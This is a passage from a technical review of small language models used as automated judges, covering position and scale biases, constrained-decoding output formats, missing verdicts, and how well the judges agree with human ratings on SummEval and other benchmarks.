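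The direction of the position bias depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B picks the first option too often, while Gemma-3-27B picks the last almost three times as often as the first. The two small judges lean slightly towards the last position on SummEval, but on Vicuna Bench Gemma-3-12B picks the first option more often (23.1%) than the last (19.0%). Gemma-3-27B has a much stronger bias than Gemma-3-12B, so small size was not a disadvantage here.

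Many decisions can change even when the average bias is slight. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, once with the standard ordering and once with the balanced set. Depending on the benchmark, the top response changed on 16% to 38% of prompts for Qwen3.5-9B and 19% to 36% for Gemma-3-12B. Ties for first place probably account for some of these changes, because scores from a single ordering at temperature zero are nearly always whole numbers.

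Scoring every text under ten orderings takes a lot of compute, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. Pooled over the judges and the two datasets with human ratings, three orderings gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. Ten runs of the standard ordering gave only 8%, because they nearly always produced the same score. The 70% and 87% are close to what averaging alone would produce. As with repeated runs, averaging over K orderings divides the variance σ² of independent random shifts by K. Going from one ordering to ten therefore removes 0.9σ², while going from one to three removes 0.67σ² (74% as much) and going from one to five removes 0.8σ² (89% as much). Balancing the orderings exactly adds almost nothing. In 10 of 12 comparisons, Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the results from those of the same number of random orderings.

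Part of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than from reducing position bias, because an average over several orderings can be 3.6 or 4.2 instead of a whole number. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature and averaged the scores, Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias stayed the same. For a judge that prints only a score, Liu and colleagues' probability-weighted score also breaks ties, and it needs only one reading.

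When one prompt asks for several scores, as Laddha and colleagues' did, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of criteria and compared each criterion's average score in its best and worst positions. On SummEval, the gap averaged 0.53 points out of 5 for Qwen3.5-9B, with a maximum of 0.80, and 0.21 for Gemma-3-12B. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Averaging over the rotations raised Gemma-3-12B's correlation with human ratings on SummEval from 0.455 to 0.486, but a prompt that asks for only one score avoids the problem.

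### When 1 means excellent

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested the numbers themselves by turning the scale upside down, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. The criteria stay the same. To compare the two runs, they convert each reversed score s back to the normal scale:

remapped score = 6 − s

An excellent summary should get a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale, so the 1 becomes a 5 and the two scores agree. If a judge gives the summary a 5 both times, the reversed score becomes a 1, four points below the normal score.

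Kim and colleagues also made the comparison that Li and colleagues had left out. Each judge scored the texts twice with the normal scale and once with the reversed one, all at temperature zero. The share of exact matches between the two normal runs measures ordinary variation, and subtraction removes it:

reversal deficit = (matches between two normal runs) − (matches between a normal run and the remapped run)

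On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B matched its own earlier scores 97.7% of the time without reversal and 80.8% of the time after it, so reversal added about 17 percentage points of disagreement beyond the judge's usual variation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same match rate after reversal, 81.9%, but its rate without reversal was only 86.2%, a difference of about 4 points. A raw flip rate would make the two judges look about equally sensitive to the numbers.

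The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 it exceeded 0.02, the margin Kim and colleagues allow for noise. Describing every level of the scale did not reliably reduce the deficit. SummEval's prompt described only the two ends of the scale, while BiGGen Bench's described all five levels. Yet two of the seven judges had larger deficits on BiGGen Bench, and GPT-4o-mini's were nearly equal, at 0.249 and 0.242.

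The smallest of the four open models tested in this study had 27 billion parameters, and the largest had 122 billion. The other three judges were hosted OpenAI models of undisclosed size. The results also give no trend to extrapolate to smaller models, because the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks.

The test is easy to repeat on a small judge because it takes three runs and no human labels. But a judge that gives everything a 3 passes perfectly, since 6 − 3 = 3, and a test of repeatability has the same flaw.

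The numbers on a rating scale can affect how well a small judge's scores agree with people's. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept a five-point scale but renumbered it 0 to 4, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. The prompt defined the criterion but didn't describe each level. On SummEval's coherence ratings, Qwen2.5-14B's scores had a Spearman correlation with people's of 0.468 with the usual 1 to 5 and 0.313 with 2 to 6. Llama-3.1-8B also did worst with 2 to 6, at 0.257, and did best with 3 to 7, at 0.426. Models from the same family tended to overuse the same number. With 2 to 6, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models mostly gave a 4, whatever the summary.

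Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, found that judge models favoured certain numbers even with no text to judge. They asked five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for a random number within the scoring range. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the highest numbers, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B favoured 1. Adding the description of a scoring task to the request changed the pattern considerably, so a developer can't measure a model's number bias once and reuse the result for every task.

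### Tests on faithfulness scores

Most of these benchmarks measure general quality. BiGGen Bench, FLASK, MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench mix accuracy with helpfulness, reasoning and style, and HANNA contains ratings of stories for qualities such as surprise. SummEval is the main exception because it has separate ratings for faithfulness.

Kim and colleagues reversed the scale for three of SummEval's qualities, and faithfulness was the least affected for six of their seven judges. Its deficit was only 0.018 and 0.004 for the two Qwen3.5 judges, and slightly negative for GPT-5-mini. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had its largest deficit, 0.087, on faithfulness. On BiGGen Bench the least affected ability was grounding, which also involves checking a response against given material. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that scores are more robust when the judge can check a text against something outside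 it, and they point out that safety had one of the largest deficits despite fairly explicit criteria.

The result could also be due to SummEval having few borderline cases, since most of its faithfulness ratings are near the top of the scale. Scores for borderline cases are the most likely to change when the scale does. Summaries with more hallucinations, or subtler ones, would be a harder test.

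For all six of Xu and colleagues' judges, including the two small ones, the average faithfulness score on SummEval depended significantly on where faithfulness came in the list of four qualities. Their results for the order of score levels combine the four qualities, so they don't show how that order affected faithfulness alone. Fujinuma included faithfulness and relevance to check that the score range affected more than coherence. On relevance, Qwen2.5-14B's correlation was 0.500 on a 1 to 5 scale and 0.380 on a 2 to 6 scale.

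The evidence therefore gives no good estimate of how often a small judge's faithfulness scores would change if only the order of the rubric's levels changed. A developer can measure this by scoring a few hundred summaries twice with the levels listed from lowest to highest and once with them listed from highest to lowest, then subtracting the disagreement rate between the two identical runs from the disagreement rate between the two orders.

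### Which remedies bring scores closer to people's?

Averaging scores over three to five random orderings of the rubric's levels is the best-supported method for small judges. The gains on SummEval were modest (0.050 and 0.035) in a comparison with ten readings on each side, and neither small judge improved on HANNA.

Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales raised agreement with people, compared with one normal run, in 13 of the 14 combinations of judge and benchmark that Kim and colleagues tested on SummEval and BiGGen Bench. But averaging uses two runs instead of one, which could explain the gain. For the four open-weight judges, they also compared it with two normal runs and with two reversed runs on all five benchmarks. Mixing the directions did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 settings.

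On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B did slightly worse with mixed directions than with two normal runs. That judge repeats 97.7% of its scores, so two normal runs are almost the same as one and the two comparisons should roughly agree, but the first showed a gain of 0.015 from mixing. The two analyses used different samples and treated ties differently, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit depends on how ties are counted. The reason to use both directions is that the result then depends less on an arbitrary choice of scale.

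Xu and colleagues found that telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced position bias by only 1%. Step-by-step checking reduced it by 8%, while writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by 34%. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that examples in the middle of the scale pull scores towards them. These percentages are averages over all six judges, and position bias can fall without any improvement in agreement with people.

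A developer who runs the judge locally can also correct its number habits. Asato and colleagues take the probability that the judge gives each number when asked for a random one, and adjust the scoring probabilities in the opposite direction:

adjusted log-probability of score y = original + λ × (log of the uniform probability − log of the judge's random-number probability for y)

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The strength λ has to come from examples with human scores. With the task description included in the random-number request, the average Spearman correlation for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.380 over the five judges. For ratings of helpfulness it moved only from 0.130 to 0.138. The judges gave most of those answers a 3, but 3 was not a number they favoured when picking at random, so the correction pushed the scores the wrong way.

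Fujinuma uses a second, smaller model from the same family and subtracts a weighted version of its log-probabilities from the judge's, so that tendencies the two models share cancel out. Averaged over the four score ranges, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's correlation for coherence from 0.392 to 0.438. On the usual 1 to 5 range, it rose only from 0.468 to 0.470, so most of the gain came from ranges that few people would choose. Llama-3.1-8B improved more on the 1 to 5 range, from 0.309 to 0.390, with a 1-billion-parameter model as the second model.

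*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes the rubric in a reusable form, requires the judge to cite evidence for each score, and then adjusts the results to match the boundaries between human scores. Its scores changed less when the rubric was reworded or its criteria were reordered. The adjustment again needs human labels.

The evidence for changing the number of levels is weaker. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Xu and colleagues measured position bias with two, three, five and nine levels, using a statistic that runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. Qwen3.5-9B was least biased with five levels and Gemma-3-12B with three. Both were most biased with two levels, at 0.098 for Qwen and 0.168 for Gemma. With two options, the statistic is the difference between the shares of picks that each receives, so 0.168 means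 a split of about 58% to 42%, where an unbiased judge would split 50-50. These two-level rubrics were cut down from five-level ones, so neither description fits a middling text. A well-written yes-or-no question might do better.

A small judge may not follow a criterion even when it calls for a yes-or-no answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which clinicians wrote specific criteria for each reply. Mistral-7B rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, so the judge's verdicts should have reversed. They did so for only 16.8% of replies by one model and 32.2% of replies by another. Most of the time, the judge answered "violates" to both versions.

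Some of those double rejections could be correct. If the original criterion asks the reply to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed one asks it to advise against seeing a doctor, a reply that mentions no doctor violates both. Bagaria and colleagues' other experiment is less open to this objection because they kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one reply to satisfy it and one to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge passed 59% of the replies meant to satisfy the criterion and failed 60% of those meant to violate it, a balanced accuracy of about 60%. It got both replies right in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each reply. Mistral-7B may have written some of the replies badly, although Bagaria and colleagues inspected them by hand. The study also lists a temperature of 1 for its model queries, so random variation probably contributed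 to the errors.

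## What does a strict output format fix, and what does it cost?

A strict output format largely solves the problem of getting a program to find the verdict in a judge's reply, but it does little to make the verdict correct. Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. Eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters passed the format test, but only one of them also met the study's standard for accuracy.

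### Requests, constraints and probabilities

The simplest method is to request a format in the prompt, as the earlier judge prompt does by asking for one JSON object. The model can still put a sentence in front of the object, leave out a bracket or write the score as a word. Reading such replies requires extraction rules, and the choice of rules affects the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three different rules to score the same 1,319 answers that Qwen3-8B gave to maths problems, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

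A developer can request a format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format at each step of generation. A developer can also ignore the printed reply and read the probabilities that the model gives to the possible verdicts. This changes neither the prompt nor the tokens the model can produce.

### One JSON verdict, token by token

Suppose the reply has to be `{"score": N}`, with N from 1 to 5. Before generation starts, the software compiles this format into a grammar, which determines the allowed tokens at every point. The model then calculates its probabilities as usual. The software sets the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

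new probability of an allowed token = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens

1. At the start, only an opening brace is allowed. The model may have given 70% to "Sure" and 20% to the brace, but the brace now gets 100%.
2. The format also fixes the word "score" and the punctuation around it, so the model has no choice there.
3. At the score, the five digits are allowed. Say the model gives 45% to a quotation mark (which would turn the score into text), 30% to 4, 15% to 3, 5% to 5 and 5% to other blocked tokens. The allowed tokens add up to 50%, so 4 rises to 60%, 3 to 30% and 5 to 10%.
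4. Only the closing brace can follow.

Only one token in the reply is a real choice, and the mask leaves the relative odds of the digits unchanged. Labels made of several tokens are riskier. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes constrained decoding as myopic because it checks each token without regard to where the permitted path leads. Suppose a judge may answer only "supported" or "not_supported", but without that constraint would answer "supported" 40% of the time, "not_supported" 10% and "not_sure" 50%. If "not" is a separate token, it has a 60% probability and is chosen first at temperature zero. The grammar then blocks "_sure", and the reply becomes "not_supported", although the model gave "supported" four times the probability. Labels that differ from the first token onward avoid this, as does a permitted label for unclear cases.

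Small judges sometimes produce labels outside the permitted list. Biskupski and Kleber asked models whether two statements were "similar" or "not_similar", and Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and the hosted GPT-4o-mini sometimes replied "somewhat_similar". Constrained decoding would have forced one of the two permitted labels, and the output would not have shown that the model would otherwise have produced a third.

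### Reading the score from the probabilities

The weighted score that Liu and colleagues introduced can separate texts that get the same printed score. If a judge gives one summary probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, the weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. A second summary with probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 gets 3.6, although the judge would print a 4 for both at temperature zero. Weighting should help most with judges that overuse one number. Fujinuma found that Qwen2.5 judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave the highest probability to 2, the middle score on a scale from 0 to 4, so their printed scores would contain many ties.

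The equivalent for a yes-or-no question, in the form used by *Auditing the Judge* (2026), is

P(yes) = total probability of the "yes" tokens / (total for "yes" tokens + total for "no" tokens)

A developer has to add up the probabilities for each answer because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" can be separate tokens. If the "yes" tokens add up to 0.6 and the "no" tokens to 0.2, P(yes) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The printed verdict is the same whether P(yes) is 0.51 or 0.99. With the probability, a developer can choose a cut-off that catches more hallucinations, though it also raises more false alarms. But 0.75 describes only the model's next token, so a developer needs human labels to find out whether such verdicts are right 75% of the time.

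The method can fail without any error message. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B, which is far larger than a small judge, to score texts from 0 to 100. The model wrote its scores one digit at a time, so a program that read only the first token would have taken 85 for 8 and rejected every text as incoherent. The study switched to constrained decoding, although the scores were coarser because the judge favoured round numbers. A single-digit scale avoids the misreading. Some hosted services also return only the 20 most likely tokens, which can leave out part of the distribution.

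### From 37 models to 12

Biskupski and Kleber first tested whether models could follow an output format, regardless of whether their verdicts were correct. Each model judged 15 replies for harm to a brand's reputation, at a temperature of 0.5. The test covered four formats: a verdict at the end of the text, a verdict in double brackets, a JSON object somewhere in the output, and nothing but JSON. Few models consistently returned pure JSON, and the verdict at the end was also unreliable. Most could include a valid JSON object somewhere in their output, so they adopted that format and kept the models that managed it at least 90% of the time.

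Seven models failed. Six had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was a 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the only model that small to pass. The sample was very small, though. If each model replied once per item, a second failure was enough to exclude it. A model with a true success rate of 85% would then have passed about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would have failed about one time in six. The models were also treated unevenly, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often broke the JSON and the researchers adapted their software to read its replies.

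The 30 remaining models then judged about 30 items from each of eight datasets, with five prompts and at temperature zero. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really belong in the category) with recall (the share of such items that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To pass, models of up to 9 billion parameters needed an average of 0.85 over all the prompts, and larger and hosted models needed more than 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model of up to 8 billion parameters to pass. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen2.5-14B also passed, so four of the final 12 judges were small. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was excluded because it was slow and no more accurate than models of similar size.

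This is weak evidence about hallucination. One person labelled all 534 items in the eight datasets. Six of the datasets concern unwanted content, such as instructions for crimes or personal information. Only 68 items, or 13%, test truthfulness, and for those the judge had a reference answer to compare with. Averaging over five prompts also lowered the scores of models that did well with only some of them. Biskupski and Kleber dropped two poorly performing prompts after this stage, and most of the smaller models did better with simple prompts than with long ones. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

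Ten models of up to 8 billion parameters could write the JSON but gave too many wrong verdicts, which constrained decoding would not have fixed.

### Valid structure with the wrong content

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured structure and content separately. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters completed 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt or writing calls to other software. Every output had a valid structure with constrained decoding, compared with 79% to 100% of outputs without it, depending on the model.

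Content also improved, though not to perfect accuracy. With XGrammar, one of two constrained-decoding tools in the study, content accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.986 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.871 to 0.943 for Qwen3-0.6B. Some of the original errors were only in format. Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini had written prices as text instead of numbers, and requiring numbers raised their score on the receipt from 0 to 1. The constraint couldn't fix Qwen3-0.6B's comprehension errors. When asked to search the web and then send an email, it produced only the search, which the format allowed.

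On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". The percentages are rough, because each of the 14 tasks is worth about 7 percentage points, but the email shows a fault that a structural check cannot detect. A judge could likewise fill its explanation field with meaningless text or leave it blank. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that some judges of code comments returned valid JSON with no usable content.

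Verma found a similar gap when models had to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. Enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. Larger models have this problem too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, all with at least 8 billion parameters where the size is public. Nearly all the replies followed the required structure, but the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right when extracting facts from text.

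### How much accuracy does the format cost?

Verma also measured whether a format makes the answers themselves worse. The models attempted 200 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a maths test, in five repetitions. They first answered freely, then were asked for JSON, and then answered under a grammar that enforced it. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on MATH-500, a test of harder problems from mathematics competitions. The table shows the share of correct answers. Lee and colleagues' JSON results are averaged over three versions of the prompt.

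| Test and model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Verma): Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| GSM8K (Verma): Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| MATH-500 (Lee and colleagues): Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500 (Lee and colleagues): Olmo3-7B | 90.5% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| MATH-500 (Lee and colleagues): SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |

In Verma's test, asking for the format lowered scores only slightly or even raised them. Enforcing the grammar then lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss and that the size of the loss depends on the model. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the loss mainly to the request. Across six open-weight models, three reasoning tests and four formats, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing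 it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6.

The two studies found opposite effects even for the same model. Asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4 points on the easier problems and lowered it by 9 on the harder ones. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and that correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. A format that shortens the working would lower accuracy more on hard problems, which may explain part of the difference. Verma doesn't identify the cause of Llama's 25-point drop, which may be specific to that test. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), where models interpreted customers' orders, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 31.7% without enforcement and 36.0% with it, a gain small enough to be noise.

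None of these experiments tested hallucination judging. A judge that prints only a score writes out no reasoning for the format to cut short, so it may lose less accuracy than a model solving an equation. The task is closer to the maths tests when a judge has to compare several statements with a source. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models under 3 billion parameters are the most at risk, because following a rigid format uses more of their limited capacity. Measuring the effect on a particular judge requires running it on the same human-labelled texts with and without the enforced format. The effect on speed is easier to predict. XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4% in Chavan's tests, and constrained replies took 5% to 27% longer in Verma's.

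If the format lowers accuracy, the judge can answer freely first and convert the answer to JSON in a second call. Lee and colleagues compared this with writing the formatted answer directly, and it improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. The second call should only copy the verdict. When Biskupski and Kleber asked models to review and correct their own judgments, nearly all the results got worse, and Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B declined the most.

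### Explanation before or after the verdict

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so the verdict can draw on the explanation, including any mistakes in it, only if the explanation comes first. An explanation that comes after the verdict can only justify it. A model may not follow the order requested in a prompt, but a grammar can enforce it. Ayyagari, for example, kept the explanation first when enforcing a structure to eliminate unreadable verdicts.

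The evidence conflicts on whether a judge should give its verdict before or after its explanation. Biskupski and Kleber tried one prompt in both orders and found the verdict-first version slightly worse on average, especially for smaller models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. But in five of eight settings, putting the verdict first was more accurate than putting the explanation first or giving no explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then follow it.

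The judges were also more likely to say that a criterion was met when they gave the verdict before the explanation rather than after it. They correctly passed more of the answers that met the criterion and wrongly passed more that didn't. If the criterion is "the source supports every statement", the same shift would mean fewer false alarms and more missed hallucinations. The correct labels in this study came from a majority vote of three larger models, so the result may not hold for labels given by people.

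An explanation can also contradict its verdict. Zhang and colleagues had another model check for this. In seven of eight settings, the explanation matched the verdict more often when the verdict came first. Biskupski and Kleber read a sample of explanations and rated 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5-7B's as good, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o. Qwen's weaker explanations were often too general or didn't fit the verdict. The judge prompt shown earlier has the judge list the unsupported words before the score, which at least gives a reader something to check. These short notes differ from the long reasoning that some models write before answering.

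Putting several verdicts into one reply is riskier than either order. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all criteria in a single call was less accurate than using one call per criterion in seven of eight settings. The single call also made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, mostly on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

### Replies without a readable verdict

Without an enforced format, some replies will contain no usable verdict. Dropping these replies biases the measured hallucination rate if they are more common on hard texts and hard texts contain more hallucinations. Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 summaries and is right whenever it gives a usable verdict.

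| | Easy texts | Hard texts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With hallucinations | 40 (5%) | 100 (50%) | 140 (14%) |
| Unreadable replies | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Readable replies | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Hallucinations among readable replies | 39 (5%) | 60 (50%) | 99 (11%) |

The true rate is 14%, but the readable replies give 11%, even though the judge made no mistakes. In general, if h is the true rate, and u and v are the shares of unreadable replies for hallucinated and sound texts, then

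measured rate = h(1 − u) / ( h(1 − u) + (1 − h)(1 − v) )

This equals h when u and v are the same. In the example, u is 29% and v is 7%.

Format failures tend to be more common on hard material. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted how often a program could not find the answer in models' replies to multiple-choice questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the failure rate was 5.2% on easy science questions and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a much harder test. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rates were 0.3% and 16.1%. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but Biskupski and Kleber saw the same pattern in judges. Most of their final 12 models followed the format about 99% of the time. On the most complicated items, which contained two questions and two answers each, models of up to 32 billion parameters followed it only 74% to 85% of the time with the longest prompt.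 Biskupski and Kleber weighted their average F1 by the number of usable replies, so the conditions with the most failures counted for less.

The safest first step is to report the rate twice, counting every unreadable reply first as sound and then as hallucinated. In the example, this gives a range from 9.9% to 19.9%, which includes the true 14%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) did this for judges' error rates. Its smallest judge, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, gave unreadable output in 23% of its ratings. Counting unreadable replies one way, counting them the other way or leaving them out changed the error rate by up to 6 percentage points, though by less than 2 for five of the seven judges. *AMEL* (2026) used similar upper and lower limits after finding that the 7.1% of replies that were unreadable, most of them from two larger models,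 were unevenly spread across its experimental conditions.

Dropping unreadable replies is easier to defend when failures are rare and evenly spread. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) excluded them after checking that every judge failed less than 3% of the time and that each type of failure was about as common on altered texts as on the originals. If failures are uneven but the analyst can tell easy texts from hard ones, a better method is to calculate a rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of all texts. In the example, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% gives the correct 14%. This works only if the texts with unreadable replies are typical of their group.

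Constrained decoding prevents nearly all missing verdicts, except when a reply reaches the length limit before the closing brace. But it forces a verdict on texts the judge had trouble with, and those verdicts may be little better than guesses. A developer who runs the judge locally can record how much probability the decoding mask removed at the verdict, and have a person check the texts where it removed most of the probability.

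## How well do small judges agree with human annotators, and do size and reasoning help?

The best small judges match an answer key about 90% of the time and agree moderately well with human ratings of faithfulness, but they do little better than chance when they must rely on memory to spot false statements. Larger size helps a lot up to about 4 billion parameters and much less from there to 14 billion. Long reasoning raises accuracy for some judges and lowers it for others.

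### Why a reference answer makes judging easier

Suppose a quiz asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a model answers 1932. A judge given the reference answer "1932" only has to compare the two dates and doesn't need to know anything about the bridge.

A judge with a source article has more to do. The article might report that the two halves of the arch met in 1930 and that the bridge opened two years later, so the judge has to find both facts and combine them to work out that the bridge opened in 1932. It then has to check every other statement in the text it is judging.

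Without an article or a reference answer, the judge has to recall the correct date well enough to reject 1934, which sounds just as plausible.

Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeBoard*, asked models to judge answers to maths, science and commonsense questions without comparing them with a reference answer. Small models working alone did significantly worse than large ones. Laddha and colleagues supplied the reference answer in their main test and describe judging without one as a distinct and harder task.

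### Sixteen judges against an answer key

In that test, two models (Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B) each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks of maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge then marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. A program set the true labels by comparing each final answer with the answer key, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that program, not with human annotators. Based on the two models' scores, a judge that always answered "correct" would have been right about 68% of the time.

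The table gives each judge's accuracy when its verdict is limited to ten tokens and when it reasons first in a reply of up to 8,192 tokens. Three of the judges always reason at length, so they have no ten-token result. The last two columns show the Spearman correlation with expert ratings on SummEval, averaged over its four qualities and for faithfulness alone. Laddha and colleagues report these correlations for the best eight judges.

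| Judge | Parameters | Ten tokens | Long reasoning | SummEval, average | SummEval, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | −0.013 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | 0.078 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | 0.293 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | 0.154 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | 0.322 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | 0.324 | – |
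| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 0.052 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 0.219 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 0.430 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | 0.453 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | 0.487 | 0.521 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2% | 87.6% | 0.375 | 0.342 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8B | – | 83.3% | 0.325 | 0.402 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.520 | 0.555 |
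| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | – | 88.2% | 0.479 | 0.486 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | – | 88.8% | 0.489 | 0.501 |

Within the Qwen3 family, ten-token accuracy rises by 20 points between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but by only 2 points between 4 and 14 billion. A model's family can matter more than its size. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, beat both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in every column where all three have results. Qwen2.5-7B had a ten-token accuracy of 95.9% on maths but 58.7% on general reasoning, and Laddha and colleagues suspect that its training leaned heavily towards maths.

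The best judges seem to reach the same maximum score on some benchmarks. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accounts for about 60% of Phi-4's disagreements with the labels. With long reasoning, six judges from two families all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on it. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the commonsense knowledge the questions require. But a judge that has the correct option in its prompt shouldn't need much of that knowledge, and judges of such different sizes would not normally score so nearly the same. The labels could be partly responsible, because if the labeling program misread which option a model had chosen, every competent judge would appear to be wrong on the same items. Phi-4's score of 89.6% may therefore understate how well it compares an answer with a reference.

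### Agreement with people on SummEval

On SummEval, the judge sees a news article and a summary, but no reference summary. Phi-4 had the highest correlation with the experts, both on average (0.520) and for faithfulness (0.555). A correlation of 0.555 would mean the judge put two random summaries in the same order as the experts about 69% of the time, if scores followed a bell curve and had no ties. SummEval has many tied ratings, so the 69% figure is only a rough guide.

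The result is similar to the 0.507 that Liu and colleagues got from GPT-4 in 2023, although the two studies used different prompts and may have calculated the correlation differently. It is also broadly similar to the correlations for Tiwari's two judges on factual questions. The prompt asked for all four scores in one reply, which probably lowered the correlation, since Zhang and colleagues found that judges were usually more accurate when they scored each criterion in a separate call.

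For faithfulness, increasing model size beyond 4 billion parameters improved agreement with human annotators very little. The three larger Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.495, 0.478 and 0.521, and differences this small could be due to chance. When scores of 4 and 5 were counted as good, Qwen3-4B had the highest kappa for faithfulness, 0.534, followed by Phi-4 with 0.519. Phi-4-mini had a kappa of only 0.244, though it has almost as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

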